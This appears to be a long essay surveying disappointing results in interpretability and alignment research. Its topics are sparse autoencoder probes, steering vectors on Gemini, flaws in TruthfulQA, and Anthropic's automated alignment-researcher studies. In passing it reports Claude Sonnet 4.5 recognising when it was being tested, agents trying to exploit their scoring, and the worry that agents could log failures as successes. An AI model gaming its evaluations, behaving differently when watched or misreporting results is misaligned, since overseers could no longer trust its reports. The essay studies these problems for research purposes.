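Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited three other pieces of work in which SAEs had lost to simpler methods: Kantamneni's study, an attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and a study of steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). The few clear successes for SAEs were mostly on narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing a particular kind of code.

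SAEs also had known defects. One is feature absorption, in which a unit for a general concept stops responding to cases that a more specific unit covers. Someone relying on the general unit will miss those cases without any sign that something is wrong.

The researchers argued that no single failure meant much, since the task might not suit SAEs, but that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods. This argument is reasonable, but it is stronger if the failures are independent, and these were less independent than the list suggests. Nanda was the senior author of Kantamneni's paper, Rajamanoharan advised on it, and Arthur Conmy, also on the DeepMind team, had co-written the study on forgetting. Both probing studies used SAEs that the team had trained. But Kantamneni and his colleagues also repeated their main tests on a Meta model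 with another group's SAEs, and the lead researchers had hoped for the opposite result.

The team stopped basic research on SAEs only "for the moment", kept them as a tool, and said that developments such as real progress on their main defects might change its mind. It speculated that the field had invested too much in them. A team can justify such a decision by showing that its next month of work would probably achieve more elsewhere, even if the method has some use.

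Many readers nevertheless treated the probing experiment as the reason for the decision. Nanda later admitted that it was awkward to announce his overall change of mind together with research that was only one factor in it. He added that team members disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment. Two separate posts might have prevented the confusion, but a moderator who promoted the update on the forum LessWrong liked that the researchers had reported both their negative results and how much these had changed their plans.

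### Whether the test was about sparse autoencoders

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the failure. The SAEs might not have learned the relevant concepts cleanly, or might have missed some. They might have learned accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the relevant ones. Or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. The researchers guessed that several of these explanations were true, and said they were now much less sure that a perfect SAE should outperform other methods.

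Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, thought this was the main problem with the test. Even if an SAE had split the activations completely into concepts that people understand, he would not have expected a sparse probe to do much better than a dense one on new kinds of data. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He therefore thought the failure should lower expectations of interpretability in general, in a setting where he saw little reason for it to help.

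He also argued that a linear probe is not an interpretability method if nobody looks at what it has learned, and that a task such a probe can do well didn't need interpretability. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the units to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. This could help if an accidental pattern and the real one always occur together in the available data, because training on that data alone can't separate them.

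Nanda replied that if SAEs are justified by their practical use, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content if they had performed nearly as well as the linear probe. He took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were bad at finding it. Conmy was closer to Marks on the wider lesson. He had lowered his expectations of interpretability as a whole and moved to other work.

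The probes on reconstructed activations best answer the objection, although Nanda did not mention them in his reply. They could use everything in the reconstruction, so they did not rely on the idea that a few concepts generalise better. They still lost accuracy on new kinds of prompt, which means that the SAE had discarded relevant information. This is a limitation of these SAEs rather than of interpretability in general.

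Kantamneni and colleagues also ran a small version of the fairer test. For three tasks with shifted data, they had a language model read descriptions of the eight most useful units and rank them by relevance, then kept only the top ones. This raised the score on two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the probes had lost far more than that when the data changed. The gains may have been small because relevant units can also fail on new data. The living-room unit, for example, was correctly described, and removing irrelevant units could not have made it work in French.

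Another reader argued that an SAE might have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one used to label the data. A probe on that concept would then score worse on the test, even though it is the concept researchers should want to find. The reader suggested testing how well SAEs predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request.

Artificial data avoids this ambiguity because the researchers know the true features. On such data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 0.974 for linear probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE design. A detector with an F1 score of 1 finds every instance of a feature and raises no false alarms. The probes had the advantage of labelled examples, but a perfect SAE would have matched them because the data contained the true features. This makes it more likely that poor SAEs were at least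 part of the problem in the harmful-intent test, although real activations may differ from artificial ones.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides mostly agreed. One of the DeepMind researchers compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without using labels. Clustering can give a useful first impression, but it often divides things in ways that people wouldn't choose, and a method that learns from labels usually does better once someone knows what to look for. Marks agreed and said he had never expected more from SAEs. He also accepted that people who had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate account of how a model works had good reason to change their minds.

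### What happened to sparse autoencoders afterwards

The Google DeepMind team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure practical progress. In its retrospective, the team called its earlier reliance on reconstruction and sparsity a significant tactical error that had slowed its research.

The retrospective also describes a later case from Anthropic. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had learned to recognise when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not outperform it. The DeepMind team had expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier, so it counted the case as further evidence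 for its decision. The retrospective also mentions a partial counterexample, a study in which SAEs were better at detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

The team continued to invest heavily in SAEs, although it thought the method had already received too much investment. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, with SAEs for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that basic research on SAEs was no longer a priority, but hoped that others would find them useful.

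McDougall and colleagues describe the release as a response to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex tasks. Anthropic had kept working with close relatives of SAEs, including cross-layer transcoders, which imitate the computation inside several layers instead of rebuilding the activations of one. Its researchers used them to find signs that a model plans ahead.

Research on SAEs continued through 2026, with mixed results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which one part stays frozen. On probes with five units, the frozen versions were only 3 to 8% worse. This may mean that much of the training adds little. It may also mean that sparse probing is bad at telling good SAEs from poor ones, which would weaken some of the earlier evidence against SAEs.

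*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes SAEs' poor results to the way they compute the strengths of their features. An SAE computes them all in one quick step, which can fail on combinations of features it did not see in training. Sparse coding, a slower method, searches for the best combination separately for each input, and it recovered the features in a small artificial example where SAEs failed. Linear probes can also fail on new combinations if a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The near-perfect performance of the probe for harmful intent may therefore be a poor predictor of how well probes will do on other tasks.

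Some of this later work makes the kind of comparison Kantamneni and his colleagues had asked for. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares its SAE probes with probes on the full activations and on randomly chosen units. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) instead uses SAEs to recognise when an input is unlike a model's training data.

The newer results mostly support the team's narrower conclusion that a simple probe or steering vector will usually do at least as well as an SAE when people know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. It is harder to judge whether the field had invested too much in SAEs, because that depends on how useful they are for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

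Google DeepMind still considers SAEs powerful for this purpose, citing an exercise in which researchers had to discover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. But Marks, who worked on that exercise, has said that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline there as well. Kantamneni and Engels suggested a benchmark in which people answer many questions about a model in a short time. They thought SAEs might perform best, because SAE tools are ready to use and SAEs can reveal a second or third pattern that a single linear probe would miss.

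## Steering vectors for Gemini: a gain that a new model erased

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had found that a simple probe did better than its sparse autoencoders. Another team at the company built steering vectors that clearly beat the simple baseline of prompting on one version of Gemini, but the lead disappeared with the next version. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja published this result in early 2025, along with a postmortem of the team's mistakes.

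### How the vector worked

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers towards some behaviour. In the older method of making one, contrastive activation addition, researchers run the model on each of many questions twice, first with an answer that shows the behaviour they want and then with one that shows the opposite. The average difference in activations is the steering vector. This method had worked on Gemini 1.0, but early tests suggested that it did not work on Gemini 1.5.

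The team therefore used a method from Cao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), who call it BiPO; the DeepMind team called it BiDPO. It starts with a vector of zeros and adjusts it to minimise the average of

−log σ(β[log(p′(right)/p(right)) − log(p′(wrong)/p(wrong))]).

Here p is the probability of an answer without the vector and p′ the probability with it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. If the vector raises the right answer from 40% to 60% and lowers the wrong one from 30% to 15%, the expression in brackets is log 1.5 − log 0.5, or about 1.1. The vector is trained to increase this value. In about half of the training steps, the method subtracts the vector and swaps the two answers, so that the opposite direction produces the opposite behaviour. The DeepMind team found that this made little difference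 and recommended leaving it out.

The team trained the vector on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception. The main goal was to make the model more truthful in general. The team hoped steering would improve performance beyond what prompting and fine-tuning could achieve, with less data and fewer trained parameters. They also hoped developers could make and test a vector quickly, for instance in response to a new jailbreak.

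One baseline was to put solved examples in the prompt before each new question. The other was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's tables of weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each. A full correction to a 4,000 by 4,000 table has 16 million numbers. The smallest kind of LoRA builds the correction by multiplying one column by one row, so it needs only 8,000 numbers per table. A steering vector for a model of that width has 4,000 numbers in total.

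### Two versions of Gemini

The team did its first tests mainly on Gemini 1.5v1 Flash, and then repeated many of them on Gemini 1.5v2.

| Measure | Gemini 1.5v1 | Gemini 1.5v2 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score without help | 74.6% | 75% |
| With 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| With the steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| With LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |
| Vector and LoRA together | 93.3% | no better than LoRA alone |
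| Vector trained on a single example | gain of over 10 points | no significant gain |
| Answers written without options to choose from | better in 56.6% of comparisons | slightly worse |
| Preference of a client inside Google | steering | prompting |

The vector added 16 points on the first version and 17.6 on the second. But the new version was much better at learning from examples in its prompt, so prompting alone could now give the same improvement. The gap between 92.6% and 95% is about six questions out of 256, which could be chance, so the vector may have worked as well as prompting.

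If the vector and a 256-example prompt score the same, the vector could still be the better choice, because the prompt takes extra computing power every time the model answers a question. But a LoRA needs no extra computing power either once developers merge it into the model's weights. It also needed surprisingly little data on the new version, where 16 examples raised the score by 13 points. The vector's only clear advantage over LoRA was that it had fewer numbers to train. Turner and Kurzeja reported no direct test of whether the vector would let developers fix problems faster.

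The first results had included a warning sign. The same 256 examples added 17.8 points when the team used them for LoRA but only about 4 when it put them in a prompt. In hindsight, the researchers thought Gemini 1.5v1 had been unusually bad at learning from examples in its prompt, and that noticing this earlier might have saved them a lot of time.

### Errors in the tests

The researchers also tested the vector on HaluEval, in which a model has to say whether a proposed answer is made up, but they later discovered that their labels were the wrong way round. With the reversed labels, the first version's score on one part of the test rose from 25% to 56%, which looked like evidence that the vector had made the model more truthful in general. If the model always gave one of the two possible answers, its true accuracy had fallen from 75% to 44%. The starting score of 25% should have raised suspicion,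 since guessing gets about half the answers right on a yes-or-no task.

The tests were also flawed. In many TruthfulQA questions, several wrong options say nearly the same thing. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about and offers both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Neither can be the only right answer, so both can be ruled out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) estimated that simple rules of this kind could score 79.6% without seeing the question, though he later noted that this might be slightly too high. His own attempt scored about two thirds, compared with 22% for guessing. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a rule that labels every answer longer than 27 characters as made up is right 93% of the time.

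The vector may therefore have taught Gemini to spot the odd option out. The results on the second version fit this explanation, because the 17.6-point gain disappeared when the model had to answer TruthfulQA questions in its own words. A vector trained on one example is very unlikely to have taught the first version any facts, although it might have made the model more likely to use facts it had already learned.

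Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded to Turner's analysis in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* by releasing a version with only two options per question. They thought past results were probably still valid because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the original set, which suggested the extra options were not helping them. This is a weak test, since guessing alone gets half of the two-option questions right. It also provides little evidence about a vector or prompt made from hundreds of TruthfulQA questions, which could teach a model a shortcut it would not otherwise use.

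The validation set was also too small for the team to find small improvements and combine them. With 256 questions, the team needed a gain of about 10 points to be confident that the gain was real.

The postmortem's first recommendation is to read a representative sample of every dataset by hand, including the labels. The researchers also wished they had found some of the negative results earlier by testing longer written answers sooner. Changes in the software they relied on had broken parts of their experiments without their noticing. They lost several days of engineering time and some results were compromised, so they recommended automatic checks from the beginning. They also had not saved enough data to fully compare prompting on the two versions in the write-up, because they had not expected to need the old model's results again.

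### What an earlier paper would have claimed

Turner and Kurzeja do not discuss whether they could have published before the update, so we can only infer what an earlier paper would have reported. Their first results would have made it attractive, since it could have shown that the vector beat a prompt with 256 examples by about 12 points, nearly matched LoRA with far fewer trained parameters, improved on LoRA when the two were combined, worked with a single training example, and made Gemini better at recognising made-up answers.

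The near match with LoRA would have held up on the next version of Gemini. The lead over prompting and the gain from one example were real on Gemini 1.5v1, but they would have misled readers about that next version. Combining the vector with LoRA improved the result by 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.7, so the improvement had little support even at the time. The claim about made-up answers was false. Outsiders could not have checked any of this on Gemini itself, because Google does not let them alter the model's activations.

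Delaying publication was better than releasing immediately here, because most of what the early paper offered would soon have been worthless. But the researchers' account doesn't suggest that they were waiting for a second model to test the method on. A team can avoid relying on such luck by running its baselines on several models before it publishes, especially if a baseline does unexpectedly badly on the first.

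If the team had dropped the project without publishing, the main public evidence about the method would have been the paper by Cao and colleagues. In their main experiments, they found that it did much better than other steering methods on small open models but did not compare it with LoRA or with a prompt containing solved examples. Another team could easily have read the paper, tried the method on a large model and spent months finding out what DeepMind already knew.

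Readers would also have lost the criticism of TruthfulQA, which may have been the project's most useful result. The criticism applies even to researchers with no interest in steering. Turner found about 200 papers that mentioned the multiple-choice version, and Evans and colleagues say his analysis led them to replace that version.

### Turner's reasons for publishing

Turner called the result "largely negative" and said he wanted to share it to increase scientific understanding of steering. He still expected steering to be useful for particular purposes. The team was most interested in adding the vector only for certain inputs, because adding it to every input had made Gemini worse at a general knowledge test when the model reasoned step by step.

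Turner also publicly credited Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, whose scepticism had predicted the outcome better than Turner's own view of steering had. Greenblatt had been sceptical in advance, whereas critics of Redwood's injury classifier had called it a predictable failure only after the project ended. The steering result is therefore some evidence that Greenblatt's judgement on such questions is worth listening to.

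A comment under the post, evidently by Turner, describes his reaction when the negative results began to arrive. He noticed himself looking for ways around them, asked himself what hurt most, and realized it was losing a bet. He then made himself say aloud that he had been wrong to be excited about this line of research and that Greenblatt had been more right, and he found the rest easier after that.

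### Steering on other models

Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford (2025) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. *AXBENCH* tested how well different methods could make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. It used 500 concepts for each of four settings in two open Gemma models, with two and nine billion parameters. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the instruction scores zero.

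Prompting had the highest average, at 0.89, followed by several kinds of fine-tuning, including LoRA at 0.62. The best steering method scored 0.54, and a vector made from average differences scored 0.24. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the small model and almost 1.1 on the large one, while the best steering method did no better on the large model. DeepMind saw the same change between two versions of Gemini, so its result is less likely to be peculiar to Gemini or TruthfulQA. As models get better at following instructions, prompting becomes a stronger baseline for steering to beat.

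In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued for a new training method, partly by citing the Gemini result as evidence that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models. This slightly misstates Turner and Kurzeja's finding. The vector added about as much on Gemini as it had on a small Llama model, and lost only its lead over prompting. But the Stanford researchers also tested BiPO themselves on the two Gemma models from AxBench. Vectors trained with it scored about 0.2, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for their own method and 0.7 to 1.1 for prompting.

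They thought BiPO did badly because its formula compares every probability with the unsteered model's, which discourages large changes in behaviour. Their method, which drops this comparison, narrowed the gap with prompting and closed it in one of the four settings. It also did much better than prompting when the developer wanted the model to avoid something and the user told it to ignore the developer's instructions. On a model with 27 billion parameters, the vector scored 0.73 in this test and the better of two prompts scored 0.28. Users could override the developer's prompt more easily in larger models, because those models were better at following the user's instructions. The ability to follow instructions makes prompting a strong baseline but can also make it easier to defeat, so steering may still be worth using for particular purposes such as this one.

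A vector that works on average can still fail on individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made vectors from average differences for 36 kinds of behaviour in a small Llama model. All the ways of preparing the training examples worked on average, but the vector made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

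Vectors worked more reliably when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two kinds of answer hardly overlapped. Researchers can check both before using a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis that appeared online in February 2026, argues that many behaviours are too complicated for one fixed direction to represent. Braun and his colleagues expected their findings to apply to BiPO as well but had not tested this. If the findings do apply, the 16 points on Gemini could include questions that the model had answered correctly until the team added the vector.

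## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, 2026: a benchmark gain that did not transfer

Google DeepMind's steering vectors stopped outperforming prompting when the team tested them on a newer model. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger gain, from a method that AI agents had found and tested themselves, but it also failed to carry over to a production model. A second Anthropic study in August used more varied tests, and its gains held up better. The agents tried far more methods than people could describe one by one, so how Anthropic handled the failures matters.

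### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are, and some of the answers they provide for training will be wrong. Researchers can study this problem now by using a weak model in place of the people. The weak model, called the teacher, labels examples, and a stronger model, called the student, learns from those labels. If the student only learns to copy the teacher, it will repeat the teacher's mistakes, but it may already be capable of better answers. Weak-to-strong supervision aims to find a training method that draws out this capability.

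The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w).

Here w is the teacher's accuracy, s is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and c is the student's accuracy after learning from correct labels. Suppose w is 60% and c is 80%. A method that brings the student to 64.6% recovers 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.23. A method that brings the student to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. If the student ends up less accurate than its teacher, the PGR is negative.

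Calculating c requires correct labels, so researchers can measure PGR only on tasks where the right answers are known. PGR is therefore a proxy metric, since the main goal is a method that works on tasks where the right answers are unknown.

### The April study

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The student had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and the student a Qwen model with four billion, small enough that each training run took less than two hours. The agents proposed methods, trained the student and sent its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. They also shared their findings and code with each other.

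Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of some training examples. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, explains that without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They still reached almost three times the human score.

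The comparison with people is loose. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' versions. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whatever did best on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, though luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23. In both this study and the later one, some agents tried to exploit the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they found.

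### Where the gain stopped

The researchers took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and tested them on checking mathematical answers and computer code. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the method. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on judgements the student made before training, and the student was much worse at judging code than mathematics.

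The researchers then ran a test on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of preferences between chatbot replies. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers do not report the teacher's accuracy or the ceiling for this test, so there is no PGR to compare with the 0.97.

Anthropic's announcement describes the method in the Sonnet 4 test as the agents' most effective one, but according to the technical report, a different method was the most effective, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. This method first prompts the untrained student to say which reply it prefers, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong in different circumstances, such as when the student strongly prefers the other reply. It combines the student's preferences with these error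 estimates to calculate the probability that each reply is better, trains the student on those probabilities, and repeats the process with the improved student.

On Sonnet 4, the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The same weakness seems to have made the second method fail on code, since both methods need a student whose own preferences are already fairly good. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had elicited the preferences poorly, because they had asked the model only to answer A or B, without letting it reason first.

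The Sonnet 4 test is therefore inconclusive. The researchers tried one method, which was not their best, with one simple way of reading the model's preferences. If the report is right about which method they used, nobody has shown whether the 0.97 method works on a production model. The study as a whole is a partial result. Its very large gain on the proxy held on mathematics but shrank on code, and there is no evidence yet that it holds at the scale where Anthropic would want to use it.

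Wen and colleagues concluded from the tests that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents work with. They recommended that future agents search on several datasets at once and that researchers then test the results on new ones.

### How prominently the failure appeared

Anthropic disclosed the failed test immediately, in both the announcement and the technical report. But the report's opening summary omits it, as does the one-line description of the study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, where the report appeared. Outside coverage varied more. The full headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also says that the results vanished in production. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, led with the comparison to human researchers.

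| Source | Main message | Treatment of the Sonnet 4 test |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, technical report | Agents outperform human researchers, and this kind of research is already practical to automate | Absent from the summary; a later section gives the 0.5 points, the method and a likely cause |
| Anthropic, announcement | Claude can speed up experiments in alignment research | One paragraph among the results, without a figure |
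| Anthropic, blog index | Agents outperform human researchers | None |
| The Decoder | Claude won, and then the results vanished | Headline, key points and a section of the article |

The technical report gives the most useful account, because it could lead another team to try a better way of asking for preferences. A reader of the summary would learn only that the agents had won. The summary runs to several paragraphs, so it had room for a sentence about Sonnet 4. Redwood's first post on its injury classifier had a similar imbalance, which Redwood later corrected.

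The announcement described the failure in less detail and made it sound worse than it was, because it presented the method that failed as the agents' best. The failure of their best method on a production model would seriously weaken the result, but the method that failed had a PGR of 0.78 and was not their best, so its failure is much weaker evidence against the result. The Decoder repeated the announcement's version, writing that the winning method had failed.

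Jengar's article made a different mistake by describing the 0.97 as a 97% success rate. In the example above, a PGR of 0.97 corresponds to 79.4% accuracy, and the "4x" in the headline corresponds to the difference between 79.4% and 64.6%. PGR is easy to misread this way, so an announcement that uses it should probably also give the plain accuracies.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a more practical job in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour with public benchmarks, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, abandoning the truth to agree with a user). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one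 processor, and the search ended when scores stopped improving or after 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

Like PGR, the score on each benchmark is the share of a gap that a method closes, in this case the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

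The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For each of the ten failures, the researchers had hidden one benchmark from the agents. The method with the highest score in the search beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a separate test for the chosen ones. They used Petri, an open-source tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

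These tests address many of the problems with the 0.97 result. They also support the April recommendation to use several datasets, because when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

The methods kept their benefit when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger. The largest had 14 billion parameters, so this was a much smaller step than the one from a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to Claude Sonnet 4.

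### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. All had at least a year of experience and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team implemented each idea and tested it three times. The 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better than the best human one on all seven.

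But the human researchers could not test their ideas, while an agent saw the score of every attempt and could adjust the next one. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for lost abilities and scored above zero. Some of those ideas might have worked with gentler training, but the researchers had no chance to find out.

On the other four failures, the five agents took 2.8 to 14.5 hours (8.6 on average) to overtake the best human idea. The best untested human idea was therefore better than anything the agents found in their first few hours. This comparison seems fairer than the final scores, and it makes the agents' advantage look smaller and the ability to run experiments look more important.

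The agents' final score is also the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues mention this bias and say they don't regard the results as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

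Anthropic repeated the warning about iteration in its announcement, but its chart for deception shows agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%. The agents' figure averages the best results of several searches, while the human figure averages all six proposals. In the text, the agents' lead over the best human proposal is much smaller, at 20%.

Thirty further searches that began from one of the human ideas did about as well as thirty that began without one. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. Different starting points had helped a lot in April, but only the August agents began with a shared survey of the literature. It is unclear whether the survey explains the difference.

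### A production model again

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only do this by creating training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

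This is encouraging after the Sonnet 4 result, but the researchers did not repeat the test that had failed. In April they tried a method from small models on a large one, whereas in August the agent searched on the large model directly. Searching directly avoids the problem of transfer and may well be the better way to use such agents, but methods found on small models could still fail at full scale.

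The 65% is also weaker evidence than the results on small models, because the agent was trying to improve its score on Petri, which had been an independent test in the small-model experiments. Anthropic's announcement described the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's production procedure, but that procedure has to do far more than reduce ten measured failures, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already had some training with alignment-relevant data. Chen and colleagues warn that their finding does not directly apply to alignment as a whole.

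### A narrower title

The August paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* in the version available on 28 August. By 2 September, "Reliably" had been removed from the title and "Well-characterized" added.

The researchers also softened some of the text, though the main results stayed the same. In the abstract, they changed "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it, and changed the human researchers' "methods" to "one-shot methods". In the first version, they wrote that fixes are judged by an objective benchmark, not a fallible human. In the second, they wrote only that fixes are judged by benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance, and no longer used the word "objective".

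The new title is better because the study covers only failures that someone has already defined and learned to measure. The main text does not explain the changes, so a reader who saw the first version has to compare the two versions to find them.

### What happens to the failed attempts

Wen and colleagues point out that agents, unlike most human researchers, record every negative result and every unsuccessful setting by default. They suggest that these logs could help other researchers avoid the same failures and serve as training data for later agents.

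In the August study, agents had to write a short paper before each attempt, describing the method, the reasons for it, earlier work and the training data. They could not change the paper after seeing the result. A second AI model compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if the two differed or if it left out anything a reader would need to repeat the run. The agents wrote 1,601 of these papers across all the searches.

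This resembles preregistration, in which researchers publicly record a study's hypothesis and planned analysis before they know the result. It prevents an agent from inventing a rationale afterwards and lets a reader see exactly what the agent tried. But the papers were not public when the agents wrote them, and an accurate description of a method doesn't show that 30 minutes of training was a fair test of it.

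Neither study's main text mentions releasing all of the failed attempts. Wen and colleagues list a sandbox, datasets, baselines and code. SourcePulse, a site that describes software, lists much the same things in its summary of the project, *automated-w2s-research*. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, and their appendix includes a complete agent-written paper as an example. The code repositories may contain more than these descriptions mention.

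Chen and colleagues published a good deal about their failures in summary form. Their charts show the score of every attempt, including those they rejected for damaging the model's abilities, so readers can see how many attempts each success took. They also report that larger training sets did not improve scores. When they required more original ideas, the winning method did much better on Petri for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. In April, Wen and colleagues noted that methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on small models but might work on more capable ones, which is more useful to other teams than a list of unexplained low scores.

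Some evidence suggests that the agents benefited from each other's results. In a test on sycophancy, agents that could read a shared forum closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% for agents without it. Each figure comes from a single search, and the forum contained successes as well as failures, so this is only weak evidence that a record of failures is useful. The April team also found that agents did best when they could browse a full copy of the findings. Agents that had to search a database mostly used keywords and missed results they hadn't known to look for. Human researchers who consult an archive of negative results may well have the same trouble.

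The automated researchers' write-ups already exist, so releasing all of them would take less work than it would for a human team. But each one may also be less useful, because a single attempt is easy to repeat. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,601 papers would need almost seven weeks of full-time work to read them, and many would be nearly the same. About 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique, in which the model learns from its own better answers. Readers could learn a lot from their failures about the details of that technique, but almost nothing about the alternatives. An index that grouped the attempts by method, with the number of tries and the likely reason for failure, would probably be more useful to people than the raw logs, which other agents could read.

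All of this assumes that someone can tell which attempts failed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, argues that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. In such research, an agent could log a failed method as a success, and researchers relying on the log would have no benchmark to check it against.

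## Results kept inside: MIRI's nondisclosure policy and the AI companies

All six teams discussed so far published at least some of their disappointing results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI alignment, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private, good or bad. Two years later it announced that its main project had largely failed, but gave no technical details. Researchers at the large AI companies also leave some of their safety work unpublished, for a wider mix of reasons.

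### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Today's AI models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its errors. This produces systems that work well but are hard to understand. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different foundation that would let people understand and direct a capable system from the start.

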